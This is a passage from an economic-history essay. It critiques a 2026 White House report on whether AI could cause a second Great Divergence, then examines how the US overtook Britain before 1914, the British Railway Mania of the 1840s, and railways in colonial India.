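Some signs suggest that the pattern might be changing. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies. On average, developing economies use a technology at 53 per cent of the intensity of advanced ones. For the last three generations of mobile network in the data, though, the figures are 110, 98 and 135 per cent, and Fink and colleagues suggest that digital technologies may help poorer countries catch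 up. The evidence is thin. They measured mobile networks by the number of people within reach of a signal, which is a poor measure of how much people use them. They estimate that developing economies use mobile phones themselves and the internet at less than half the intensity of advanced ones.

### What the White House economists argue

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, asks whether AI will cause a second divergence if it proves as transformative as the industrial revolution. The Council never answers directly. It concludes that AI could significantly raise the GDP of "countries that embrace it" and that the United States is ahead, so its forecast is conditional, though the title suggests a firmer one.

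The Council starts from total factor productivity, which drives most growth in countries that already have plenty of capital. Productivity statistics reflect a new technology only after a delay. The Council attributes much of the productivity gain of the 1990s to investments from the 1970s and 1980s, and concludes that tracking AI now requires earlier indicators. It chooses investment, performance and adoption. Investment pays for better and cheaper models, which attract users, whose spending adds to AI companies' revenue. On most of its measures, the Council ranks the United States first, China second and the European Union third.

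The American lead is largest in private investment in AI. US companies attracted $109 billion in 2024, and Chinese companies $9 billion. Between 2013 and 2024 the American total passed $470 billion, while EU countries together attracted roughly $50 billion. The United States also spends a larger share of its GDP on research overall. In 2022 it spent 3.6 per cent, against 2.6 per cent in China and 2.1 per cent in the EU.

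Private investment alone is a poor basis for comparing these two countries, however, because so much Chinese investment comes from the state. The Council itself cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI for 2025. Adding that to China's private figure, which is for a different year, cuts the American lead from about twelve to one to less than two to one. Including American public spending would widen the gap again somewhat.

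The gap in performance is narrower still. The Council cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries have models among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, is only 11 months behind the United States. France is the only EU member among the seven. But Chinese developers depend on US hardware, which they have used to train almost all their models.

The Council's headline figure for adoption is the American share of the world's AI computing capacity. This is an odd choice, because a country's data centres may serve customers anywhere. The underlying dataset also covers only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity. The American share is very different in the Council's figures for actual use.

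| Measure | US share of world total |
|---|---|
| Venture funding for generative AI start-ups | about 75% |
| AI computing capacity, May 2025 | about 74% |
| Large AI models, 2024 | 47% |
| ChatGPT traffic, November 2025 | 19% |

Nineteen per cent is still a large share for a country with about 4 per cent of the world's people. But Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude more per person, and middle-income economies accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, while low-income economies accounted for less than 1 per cent. The Council gives no figure for use within China, which traffic to American chatbots would not measure.

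### From 1 per cent to over 45 per cent

The Council also collects estimates of how much AI will add to GDP, which it says range from 1 per cent to more than 45 per cent. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates 0.9 to 1.6 per cent for the United States over ten years, near the bottom of the range. Goldman Sachs expects 7 per cent for the world over the same period. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, get 20 to 45 per cent for the United States by assuming that AI affects every sector to some degree.

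The highest estimate is not comparable with the others. It comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2001 considered machines that could do everything people do and arrived at growth of 45 per cent *a year*. After ten years at that rate, an economy would be about 41 times its original size. The other estimates are for a single rise in the level of GDP. The Council acknowledges the difference in its notes, and it generally leaves AI that could do all human tasks out of its analysis. That is a large exclusion because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google are all trying to build such systems or more powerful ones, as the Council notes.

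Only one of the estimates deals directly with divergence between countries. Cristian Alonso and colleagues estimate a long-run American gain of 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, depending on which workers AI replaces. The gain is largest, and countries diverge, if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, presumably because cheap labour is then worth less to the countries that have the most of it.

The Council argues that events have already cast doubt on the lowest estimates. AI-related investment added 1.3 per cent to US GDP, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025, which the Council likens to the scale of nineteenth-century railroad investment. But Acemoglu was estimating how much more productive AI would make the economy, so this figure does not count against him. Spending on data centres adds to GDP while companies are building them, whether or not anyone later uses them productively. The Council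 concedes in a footnote that the 1.3 per cent comes before any productivity gains.

### How well the analogy holds

The nineteenth-century divide was between countries that adopted industrial technology and countries that adopted it late or barely at all. In Comin and Mestieri's model, long adoption lags keep non-Western countries from benefiting from the industrial revolution for about 80 years. The United States and China have no comparable divide between them, since both build and use frontier models. Low-income countries, some of which lack enough electricity to run AI, are much more like the non-adopters of 1850. Most of the comparisons in the Council's report are between the United States, China and Europe, although Nextgov's news article *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* presents the divide between wealthy and developing countries as the report's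 main subject.

Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise world GDP by 7 per cent over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. That is close to the gap in annual growth between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000, so a country that missed AI entirely could fall behind at roughly the historical speed. But that forecast was for the whole world, and a second Great Divergence would require some countries to go without most of the gain for many decades.

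China could still fall behind by using AI less intensively than the United States, as most countries that adopted the technologies of the twentieth century did. The Council has little evidence on intensity of use. Even for American businesses, its figures vary widely with the definition of use: 78 per cent of organisations use AI in some way, 45 per cent of firms pay for a subscription, and about 10 per cent use AI to produce goods and services. Computing capacity might be a partial guide to intensity, since heavy AI use requires a lot of it, but the American total includes computers that train models or serve customers abroad.

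Investment is an even more indirect sign of future gains, and the Council's example of computers suggests a wait of a decade or two. Nextgov reports that the George Washington University economist Tara Sinclair told a Brookings Institution event in December 2025 that AI would need closer to 20 or 30 years to become really transformative, because people will have to create new businesses to use it. Her estimate may be too long. The Council cites research in which the price of using AI models falls at least ninefold a year, whereas steam power in Lancashire cotton mills cost as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800. Cheaper AI removes one of the main obstacles that slowed the adoption of steam, but companies still have to reorganise and train their staff.

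The Council's investment figures would matter most if AI could do all human tasks, a case the Council sets aside. Computers would then substitute for workers, and a country's computing capacity would in effect add to its labour force. Owning three-quarters of the world's capacity would be a far greater advantage than any country had in the nineteenth century, when even the best machines needed people to run them.

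## How the United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany, 1870–1914

Britain stayed far richer than China and India throughout the nineteenth century, but it lost first place among the industrial countries to the United States. This is the main historical case for the view that early leadership does not guarantee the rewards. British engineers made better machine tools than American engineers did, and German chemists led the world, yet by 1914 the average American worker produced more than a British or German one. Historians agree on that outcome but disagree about when it happened and how much of it was due to the spread of technology.

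### When the United States passed Britain

By Maddison's estimates, total American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, largely because the United States had more people by then. American steelmakers outproduced British ones by the early 1890s. It is harder to date when the United States passed Britain in output per worker and income per person. In *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom*, Broadberry and Irwin (2004) started from a comparison of the two countries around 1910 and worked back to 1840, using records of output and employment in each sector. The table gives the American level in each year, with the British level as 100.

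| | 1840 | 1870 | 1890 | 1900 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, farming | 78 | 92 | 97 | 112 | 109 |
| Output per worker, manufacturing | 239 | 183 | 194 | 196 | 202 |
| Output per worker, services | 85 | 77 | 104 | 116 | 119 |
| Output per worker, whole economy | 94 | 94 | 100 | 115 | 125 |
| Income per person | 70 | 68 | 84 | 98 | 113 |

American output per worker caught up with Britain's around 1890 and moved clearly ahead in the 1890s. American income per person did not overtake Britain's until after 1900, because a smaller share of Americans worked. In 1870 the labour force included 32 per cent of the American population and 45 per cent of the British.

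Other researchers date the change earlier. In *Changing Economic Leadership* (2013), Frankema, Woltjer and Smits made a new comparison for 1910 using the farm and factory prices of 149 products. They estimated that American income per person was about 30 per cent above Britain's that year and, projecting back, that the two countries were roughly equal from 1880 to 1900. Much of the difference comes from farming, where they find American workers nearly twice as productive as British ones, partly because they count Irish farms as part of the United Kingdom. The economists Marianne Ward and John Devereux place the United States ahead as early as 1872. All of them accept that American manufacturing was far ahead by 1900.

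The United States overtook Britain later in total factor productivity, which takes account of capital as well as labour. Broadberry (2001), in *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990*, puts the United States about 5 per cent below Britain in 1870, about 10 per cent below in 1910 and 8 per cent above in 1919–20. On these figures, American workers produced more before the First World War because they had more capital, and the American economy did not yet use labour and capital more efficiently than the British. This is a difficulty for Ding's account, which dates the power transition by income per person and output per worker but attributes it to better use of technology.

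### Germany's lead in chemistry

German firms are the usual model for leading-sector theory. In 1913 they made about 140,000 tons of synthetic dye, more than 85 per cent of the world's output. German universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research, and German firms sold around half of the world's exports of electrical products. British chemists had introduced the early process for aniline violet, a synthetic dye, but German companies later made such processes profitable, so Britain lost the rewards of the invention to a country with better chemists.

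By Broadberry's figures, output per worker in German industry rose from 14 per cent below the British level in 1871 to 22 per cent above it in 1911. But across the whole economy, German workers produced only about 60 per cent as much as British workers in 1871 and 75 per cent as much in 1911. More than a third of German workers were in farming in 1913, compared with about an eighth in Britain, and German farms were much less productive than British ones. Germany's near-monopoly in dyes could not make up for this large, less productive farm sector. Germany did not pass Britain in overall output per worker until the 1960s.

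Steel output, another common measure of German strength, is also misleading. Britain specialised in open-hearth steel, which was better and more expensive, while Germany made cheap steel by the Thomas process and exported much of it at dumping prices. British firms bought some of this steel, improved it and re-exported it, so part of the benefit of Germany's huge output went to them.

Ding argues that the larger gains from chemistry came after 1914, when firms began to use chemical processes in oil refining, food, glass and metals. American universities, above all the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, taught engineers to break any chemical process into common steps such as condensing and crystallising, so that someone trained in one industry could work in another. Germany kept its chemists and mechanical engineers apart until after the Second World War. The United States therefore gained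 more from this wider use, even though it had only seven dye-makers in 1914. The number of engineers cannot fully explain which countries gained most, because between the wars Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per person than the United States but weaker results. Ding attributes those results to poor links between British universities and industry.

### Machine tools and interchangeable parts

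For the period before 1914, Ding gives most of the credit to an older technology, machine tools, which are powered machines that cut and shape metal. Several of the most important designs date from the middle of the nineteenth century. The turret lathe (1845) let a worker use several cutting tools on the same piece in turn. The universal milling machine followed in 1861 and the automatic lathe in 1870.

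American manufacturers set up special-purpose machine tools in sequence, each performing one operation on a part. If the machines were accurate enough, any copy of a part would fit any copy of the product, and workers would no longer have to file parts by hand. This "American system of manufactures" made mass production possible.

The US government's armouries paid for early work on interchangeable gun parts in the first decades of the nineteenth century. Clockmakers developed similar methods to make clocks for ordinary customers, and showed that these methods could cut costs and greatly increase sales. The historian David Hounshell concluded that later industries such as sewing machines owed more to clockmaking than to gunmaking.

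Between 1840 and 1880, independent firms began to specialise in making the tools. Makers of different products needed to cut metal in similar ways, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg traced improved metal-cutting methods from sewing machines to bicycles and then to automobiles between 1880 and 1910. Even the best-known firms adopted the system slowly. Singer, one of the largest makers of sewing machines, did not fully adopt it until the 1870s, and the makers of the McCormick reaper, a harvesting machine, did not do so until the early 1880s.

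By 1910 almost 1.5 million Americans worked in jobs that might use machine tools, up from 95,000 in 1850. American industry in 1907 used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as British industry, and about 2.8 times as much as German industry. British machine tools were still of higher quality than American ones, and German firms built better machinery in some fields. British visitors had noticed the threat from American industry half a century earlier. In 1855 the engineer John Anderson reported that Americans were applying "special apparatus to a single operation" in almost every industry.

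The toolmakers cannot have kept much of the gain, because their industry's output in 1914 was worth only about $31.5 million, a sixteenth of what American car makers produced that year. Most of the benefit must have gone to the firms that used the tools, their workers and their customers. Some trades, such as blacksmithing, lost ground. Blacksmiths outnumbered machinists by more than two to one in 1870, but by 1910 there were nearly two machinists for every blacksmith.

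### Colleges and engineering societies

Before 1870, American mechanical engineers learned mostly through informal apprenticeships. The Morrill Act of 1862 granted federal land to the states to fund colleges teaching agriculture and the "mechanic arts". The number of engineering schools rose from six in 1862 to 126 in 1917. By 1906 the United States had 14,130 engineering students, about ten times as many as Britain.

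Engineers also set up organisations that spread knowledge across industries. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers was founded in 1880, and the older Franklin Institute in Philadelphia published manufacturing specifications. These organisations promoted common standards for components such as screw threads. A single firm had little reason to pay for a standard that would mainly help others, but all firms gained once toolmakers and their customers used the same one.

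Ding contrasts this system with those of Britain and Germany in *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), an interview published by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained many but taught them theory and gave them weak links to industry.

The dates are a weakness in this account. The student numbers are for 1906 and the count of 126 schools is for 1917, after American workers had overtaken British ones. Broadberry and Irwin describe Britain as having plenty of skilled craft workers, and American mass production as a way of managing with fewer of them. The two accounts are compatible if a limited number of American engineers designed machines that many less skilled people could operate. In Britain a century earlier, by contrast, the mechanics themselves were the advantage.

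### Did manufacturing produce the overtaking?

The manufacturing figures in the table are the most serious objection to Ding's account. American manufacturing workers already produced more than twice as much as British ones in 1840, before any of the three machine tools named above existed. Their lead was smaller in 1870 and had only partly recovered by 1910. Output per worker in services rose much more, from 77 per cent of the British level to 119 per cent. Meanwhile, farming's share of the American labour force fell from 48 to 30 per cent, which raised average output because farm workers produced less than other workers. Broadberry and Irwin attribute the overtaking mainly to these two changes.

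Transport and utilities improved most among services. American output per worker in these industries rose from 88 per cent of the British level in 1870 to 191 per cent in 1910, as companies extended the railroads' methods of handling large volumes at low margins to steamships, telegraphs and telephones. This also involved using technology widely, so it does not contradict diffusion theory in general, but it has little to do with interchangeable parts.

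Machine tools could still have contributed in two ways. American manufacturers had to keep adopting better methods to stay twice as productive as British ones, which were also improving, and machine tools may have helped them do so. Better tools may also have helped manufacturing increase its share of American workers from 11 per cent in 1849 to 22 per cent in 1909. Ding measures neither effect, and he concedes that the industries using machine tools were only a fraction of manufacturing, which made up less than a quarter of national income.

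Leading-sector theory explains the American lead less well. By one estimate, chemicals, electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern communications together accounted for only 29 per cent of American growth in total factor productivity from 1899 to 1909. Profits from exporting new products cannot have been decisive either, since foreign trade provided only 8 per cent of American national income in 1913, compared with 26 per cent in Britain.

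### Why electricity took forty years

Electricity came too late to explain the American rise before 1914, but it is the best-documented example of a long delay between invention and economic gain. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. According to History News Network's retelling of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

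Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 55 per cent in 1919. By 1929 they supplied about 78 per cent of the power that drove machinery, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In 1895, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the mill's old shafts and belts.

Keeping the shafts made sense at the time because large steam engines were efficient and electricity in large quantities was expensive or unavailable. Owners valued electricity mainly as a way to bring power from a distant waterfall or coal depot. But all the shafting still turned from morning to night, even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Engineers next divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Giving each machine its own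 motor became the usual method only in the 1920s.

David argues that most owners waited because their steam-age factories still worked, and scrapping them would have cost more than electricity could save. Expanding industries needed new buildings anyway, so they could adopt the new methods first. Without overhead shafts, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and change one section without stopping the rest.

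The gains were large when they came. In Devine's figures, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 87 per cent in the forty years to 1919 and by another 72 per cent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital halved over those forty years, then rose by half in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the surge to factories designed around electric power, which saved both labour and fixed capital. David found faster productivity growth in every major branch of manufacturing except transport equipment, which had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Growth in electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration, a strong association that still leaves plenty of room for other causes.

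Electricity also provides the clearest comparison between countries for diffusion theory. Ding dates the first central power stations in the United States, Germany, Britain and France to between 1882 and 1884, and the British engineer Charles Parsons demonstrated a practical steam turbine in 1884. Yet in 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which ranked second. British electrical engineers complained in 1892 that their country's industry was "in a backward condition" in practical use, despite its inventors. American industry's lead over Britain in total factor productivity grew from 58 per cent in 1919–20 to 88 per cent in 1929, the decade in which electrified factories became normal.

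### The penalty for taking the lead

Older theories attribute Britain's decline to its early start. The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), called this the "penalty for taking the lead". His best-known example was the small British railway wagon. Larger wagons were cheaper to run, but tracks, sidings and terminals were built for small ones, so nobody could profitably change one part of the system alone. German firms could adopt Britain's technology without its old equipment or the habits that went with it.

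The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron developed a related idea in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). A country that industrialises late can borrow methods others have worked out, and the further behind it starts, the faster it can grow once it begins. It may also need different institutions to raise the money, and Gerschenkron pointed to investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia.

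Both theories explain why a latecomer might grow quickly, but not why it would pass the leader. Germany had the advantages Veblen and Gerschenkron described and was still well behind Britain in 1911. The theories also fit American manufacturing badly, because its lead over Britain in output per worker dates back at least to 1840, when British factories were not yet old.

Veblen's reasoning works better for electricity. The factory owners David describes delayed electrification because, as Veblen argued, one new part was of limited use in an old system. But these owners were American, and the penalty fell on anyone with a usable old plant. A fast-growing country suffered less because more of its factories were new. Veblen's theory is therefore partly a theory of why technologies spread slowly, and the evidence on electricity cannot distinguish it from Ding's.

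### Resources, market size and immigration

The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that abundant land made American labour scarce, because workers could do well in farming. Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to use machines, and cheap materials let them tolerate some waste. The direct benefit of resources is clearest in mining. American coal seams were thicker and closer to the surface, and Frankema and colleagues estimate that British miners produced only 38 per cent as much per head as American ones. American manufacturing did not use more capital per worker than British manufacturing in the nineteenth century, which is a difficulty for Habakkuk's argument. But most of that capital was in buildings, so American workers may still have had more machines.

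Market size works in a similar way. A special-purpose machine is worth buying only if it will make many identical parts. The United States had a large population with fairly uniform tastes, connected by railroads, and its market was protected by tariffs that averaged 73 per cent on a sample of British exports in 1903. Some historians add that exploiting this market required giant corporations. Ding replies that mass producers accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth. This also slightly weakens his own case, since the American system was mainly a way to produce identical goods in bulk.

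The effect of immigration is easier to separate from the spread of technology, at least in part. Immigration enlarged the workforce and the market. More workers do not by themselves raise output per worker, but they can raise income per person by increasing the share of the population that is of working age. The share of Americans in the labour force rose from 32 to 41 per cent between 1870 and 1910, while the British share barely changed. In Broadberry and Irwin's figures, this accounts for roughly two-fifths of the American gain in income per person relative to Britain. Immigration explains only some of that contribution, because families were also having fewer children.

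Ding mentions resources and immigration but does not test them against diffusion. High wages, cheap materials and a big market would all encourage firms to adopt machines quickly, which he attributes to a good supply of engineers. Comparing Britain and the United States at the national level cannot separate these causes.

Comparisons within the United States give slightly better evidence. The economists William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that American counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialised decades later. Tariffs and access to the national market can't explain the difference, because all the counties shared them. Engineers also had a stronger effect on incomes than on patents, which supports Ding's claim that they mattered mainly because they helped firms to use technology. Local resources are harder to rule out, because engineers may have settled where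 there was ore or coal. The comparison also does not show how much of the American lead over Britain came from engineers.

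## British railways in the 1840s and in colonial India

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and Britain led the world in developing the technology. Railways are a harder test than cotton of how much of the benefit a pioneer keeps, because a line needs a huge amount of money before anyone can use it. In Britain, private individuals provided nearly all of that money. Most people who bought shares in the 1840s did badly, while passengers benefited greatly.

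### The Railway Mania

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to build, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. The mileage Parliament authorised each year is therefore a good measure of enthusiasm for railways. In 1843 it authorised only 91 miles. The table combines authorisation figures for later years from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) with figures on the lines in use from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

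| Year | Miles authorised | Miles in service | Annual revenue per mile in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

By 1851 companies had built only about half the mileage that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1847, but that was enough to triple the network. Railway spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the government budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko's figures imply a GDP of about £500 million in 1850, so railway investment at its peak was roughly 8 or 9 per cent of national income. According to Odlyzko, the companies had about twice as many construction labourers as the British Army had soldiers.

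Investors had some reason for confidence. A smaller boom in the mid-1830s had also looked reckless, but *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that it eventually paid its investors. Investors also needed little cash to take part. Subscribers paid a deposit of 10 per cent, and the company called for the rest as it built the line. Someone who had paid £10 towards a £100 share doubled that money if the share's value rose by a tenth and lost all of it if the value fell by a tenth. *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that this arrangement amplified the boom and allowed many schemes to raise money at once. Calls for the remaining payments later helped push prices down.

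Share prices fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had invested most of a small inheritance in one railway line. She wrote that its shares, originally priced at £50, had once reached £120 and had since fallen to £20.

The main cause was that the new lines cost too much and earned too little. Promoters promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10 per cent of the cost, before running expenses. Actual costs were 50 to 100 per cent higher, and the new lines brought in about £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, only 2.5 to 5 per cent of what they cost. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, also falsified accounts and stole from shareholders. Odlyzko argues that such fraud hid the poor results for a time but did not cause them. Construction costs stayed just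 as high after the crash, when investors were much more vigilant.

The major railway companies cut their dividends but were still paying them in the early 1850s, and railway share prices never again fell as low that century as they had in 1849. Investors funded another boom in the 1860s, which added about as much track as the first (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*). But few people thought the original shareholders had been fairly rewarded. In 1855 The Economist called the railways an honour to the country but said that "commercially, they are great failures".

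Railway enthusiasts in 1845 were roughly right about how large the industry would become, but wrong about how quickly. They expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but it didn't reach about 24,000 miles until the early 1920s. Their plans also implied that annual revenue would rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Actual revenue was £15 million in 1852 and £109 million in 1905. Being right about the technology was little help to people who bought shares in 1845, because the revenue came decades late.

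### Were the investors naive?

Odlyzko calls the Mania a "collective hallucination" because investors could have checked the forecasts. Revenue of £60 million would have been more than 10 per cent of GDP and equal to the country's total tax revenue. In the 1830s, railway companies estimated demand for a new line by using "traffic takers" to count traffic on existing roads and canals. These forecasts were very good in that decade but very bad in the 1840s. Odlyzko thinks that if investors had looked carefully at the method and its earlier results, they would have seen that the Mania had to fail.

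Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, tested whether inexperienced investors drove the boom. They used the lists of new railways' subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, had put up 1.2 per cent of the capital, and merchants 30.7 per cent. Directors of established railways, counted separately from occupation, provided 15.3 per cent. In Scotland, at least 30.6 per cent of subscribers already owned bank shares and so were not new to the stock market.

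Campbell and Turner acknowledge two weaknesses in these lists. The 1846 list includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it leaves out small investors at the height of the boom. Subscribers could also sell to someone else, and the biggest profits went to those who subscribed early and sold once trading began.

Campbell and Turner's comparison of the Great Western Railway's shareholders in 1843, 1845 and 1848 gives a better idea of who lost. Losers outnumbered gainers, largely because many people bought shares for the first time after February 1845. Merchants were more likely to have gained than lost. Allowing for other differences, women had a 51 per cent chance of losing, compared with 42 per cent for men. Inexperienced investors therefore did worse than others, even if they supplied little of the money for new lines.

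The two accounts are less opposed than they appear. Odlyzko's examples of deluded investors include Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, who were wealthy, educated and well informed. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) takes a middle position, that investors predicted short-term changes in dividends well but could not see further ahead. This seems the most plausible explanation, because experience of an established railway would help someone judge its next dividend but not how much traffic a network three times as large would attract.

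### What passengers and shippers gained

In 1970 the economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that making 1865's rail passenger journeys in England and Wales without railways would have cost an extra £48 million, a measure known as the social saving. *Time is Money* (Leunig, 2006) found that much of this figure came from a mistake. Hawke assumed that first-class passengers would otherwise have hired private carriages at two shillings a mile each, but two shillings was the price of the whole carriage, which could hold three or four people. Leunig used ten pence per person instead.

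Leunig also made two larger changes. Hawke had assumed that, without railways, third-class passengers would have travelled on the outside of a stagecoach, but witnesses at the time described people who would have walked or gone by slow wagon. Leunig assumed they would have walked. Leunig also included the value of time, which Hawke had left out. Trains in 1865 averaged about 22 miles an hour, measured in a straight line, compared with 7.8 for a coach and about 2.5 for a walker. Leunig valued the time saved using passengers' wages, with a lower value for leisure trips in the better classes.

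The revised saving was £32.2 million, or 5 per cent of the GDP of England and Wales. About half of this was money and the rest was time. Third-class passengers paid £4.6 million in fares for journeys that would have cost them nothing on foot, but they saved time worth £10.6 million.

A social saving overstates the benefit, because many people would not have made these journeys at the old cost. After a standard adjustment for this, Leunig's figures give passengers a net gain of £19 million. They paid the railway companies £12.5 million in fares that year, so their net gain was about one and a half times the companies' revenue from them. By 1912 the net gain had grown to 6 per cent of GDP, mostly because many more poor people were travelling by train.

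Leunig's estimate leaves out freight, and therefore most of the benefit to shippers. Odlyzko notes that before the railways, coal could cost twice as much a dozen miles from the mine as at the mine, even where the roads were good. Crafts's growth accounting, described earlier, covers railways as a whole and puts their largest contribution between 1850 and 1870, after the Mania's investors had taken their losses.

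Passengers and shippers gained partly because investors made mistakes, since better forecasts would have led to fewer railways. A reviewer made a similar point in 1841 about the boom of the 1830s, quoting the common remark that investors would have paid for less than a tenth of the lines if the estimates had been honest, and then congratulating the country on the result.

### How railways spread abroad

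Railways spread quickly from Britain. Germany's first steam railway opened in 1835 with a locomotive built in Newcastle and an English driver. British companies were building railways in India by the early 1850s. In 1912 India, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Uruguay and the Cape colony in southern Africa together had about 137,000 kilometres of railway, more than three times as much as Britain ever had. The 1912 figures are from Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán (2024), *The growth contribution of colonial Indian railways in comparative perspective*. None of the six had a large manufacturing sector, so a country could use railways on a large scale without industrialising first.

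Railways generally cost less per mile abroad than in Britain, where land was expensive and companies built to high standards and had to take their tracks over or under roads. Britain also laid out much of its network before anyone knew how much the technology would improve or how much demand there would be. Odlyzko (2016) describes the result as wasteful, though probably less so than a centrally planned network of the 1840s would have been.

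Britain could earn money from foreign railways by selling equipment and engineering services and by investing capital. The return on capital is clearest in India, because the colonial government fixed it in advance.

### Guaranteed profits in India

Until 1869, private British companies built and ran India's main lines. The colonial government guaranteed their British investors a 5 per cent dividend and made up any shortfall from Indian revenues, so Indian taxpayers carried the risk. These terms were very good for investors compared with the Railway Mania, when many new lines in Britain took in less than 5 per cent of their cost a year, even before running expenses. The guarantee also gave the companies less reason to build cheaply.

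The government began building its own lines in the 1870s. In the early 1880s it began taking majority ownership of lines that private companies operated, and by 1912 it was the majority owner of most large systems.

The British government in India also chose every railway route, mainly for military reasons, whereas Odlyzko shows how much say private promoters had over routes in Britain. Commercial aims came second and humanitarian aims third, according to *Railroads of the Raj* (Donaldson 2018). In 1853 Lord Dalhousie, the head of the government, proposed direct lines between the provincial capitals, partly so that troops could reach any place in days instead of months. The government chose his proposal over a plan by the chief engineer, Major Kennedy, that would have kept construction costs as low as possible.

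Indian critics doubted that the country gained anything from railways. The nationalist historian Romesh Dutt wrote that they "did not add to the produce of the land", and Mahatma Gandhi thought it beyond dispute that they promoted evil.

### What happened when a railway arrived

Before railways, bullocks carried most of India's inland trade. On the best roads they covered 20 to 30 kilometres a day, and in the monsoon most roads were almost impassable. A train could travel 600 kilometres a day all year round.

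Donaldson measured how much railways reduced the cost of trade in colonial India. Freight charges leave out delays and the risk of loss, so Donaldson used salt prices instead. People in northern India bought six kinds of salt, each from a single source, such as the Kohat mine or the Sambhar lake. Differences in the price of one kind between districts should therefore reflect the cost of getting it there. Using prices from 133 districts between 1861 and 1930, Donaldson estimated how these costs changed as new lines opened. Moving goods a given distance cost about 2.4 times as much by road as by rail, and about 2.3 times as much by river. The road figure could be anywhere from 1.75 to 10, but even the lowest value is well above the cost by rail.

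Donaldson then tested whether cheaper trade raised incomes. He used the output and local prices of 17 crops to measure incomes in 192 districts from 1870 to 1930, and compared each district before and after it got a railway, adjusting for changes that affected all districts in the same year. Real agricultural income per acre rose by about 16 per cent when the railway arrived. Cheaper trade explains about half of this rise. It let farmers grow more of what suited their land and sell it elsewhere.

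However, the government might have sent railways to districts that were about to prosper anyway. To check, Donaldson looked at more than 40,000 kilometres of lines that officials planned but never built. Some came from Kennedy's plan or from a later thirty-year programme. Others had been dropped at one of three stages: the initial proposal, a rough exploration of the route, or a detailed survey that usually took several years. If officials had picked districts with good prospects, incomes there should have risen even without a railway, most of all where a line had reached the survey stage. Donaldson found no such rise. Districts with surveyed but unbuilt lines did about 7 per cent worse than districts where nobody had proposed a line, though this difference could be due to chance.

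This is strong evidence that railways raised farm incomes in the districts they reached. It is weaker evidence about who received the money, since income per acre does not separate landowners' earnings from those of tenants and labourers. Part of the 16 per cent could also have come from trade that connected districts took from unconnected ones. Donaldson adds that the study does not show whether railways made incomes steadier from year to year, an important question in a country with frequent famines.

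### Who controlled the railways, and how much it mattered

Bogart and colleagues estimated the railways' effect on the whole economy by adding together railway profits, the contribution of the capital invested, and savings on freight, fares and travelling time. They conclude that railways had raised India's GDP per person by 13.5 per cent by 1912, more than 60 per cent of its growth since 1860. Indians' incomes must have risen by somewhat less, because GDP includes profits that went to shareholders in Britain.

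India therefore gained a great deal from a network that foreigners planned and largely financed. But its total growth was so slow that the railways' large share of it amounted to only 0.24 percentage points a year, and India still fell further behind Britain.

Colonial rule does not easily explain why India's gain was no larger. Railways added 0.23 points a year in Brazil, 0.29 in Mexico and 0.35 in Argentina, all independent countries, and 0.37 in the Cape, a British colony with mostly public railways. Bogart and colleagues point instead to India's small volume of freight relative to its economy and to its low wages, which made each hour saved worth less.

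Control had a clearer effect on how the costs and benefits were divided. British officials chose routes that served the army and connected ports with inland farming regions, while many places in the interior were poorly connected to one another. They also made Indian taxpayers responsible for British shareholders' dividends. The government owned most of the network by 1912, but it was British, so public ownership did not give Indians control over these decisions.

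## American railroads: who paid for them and who gained

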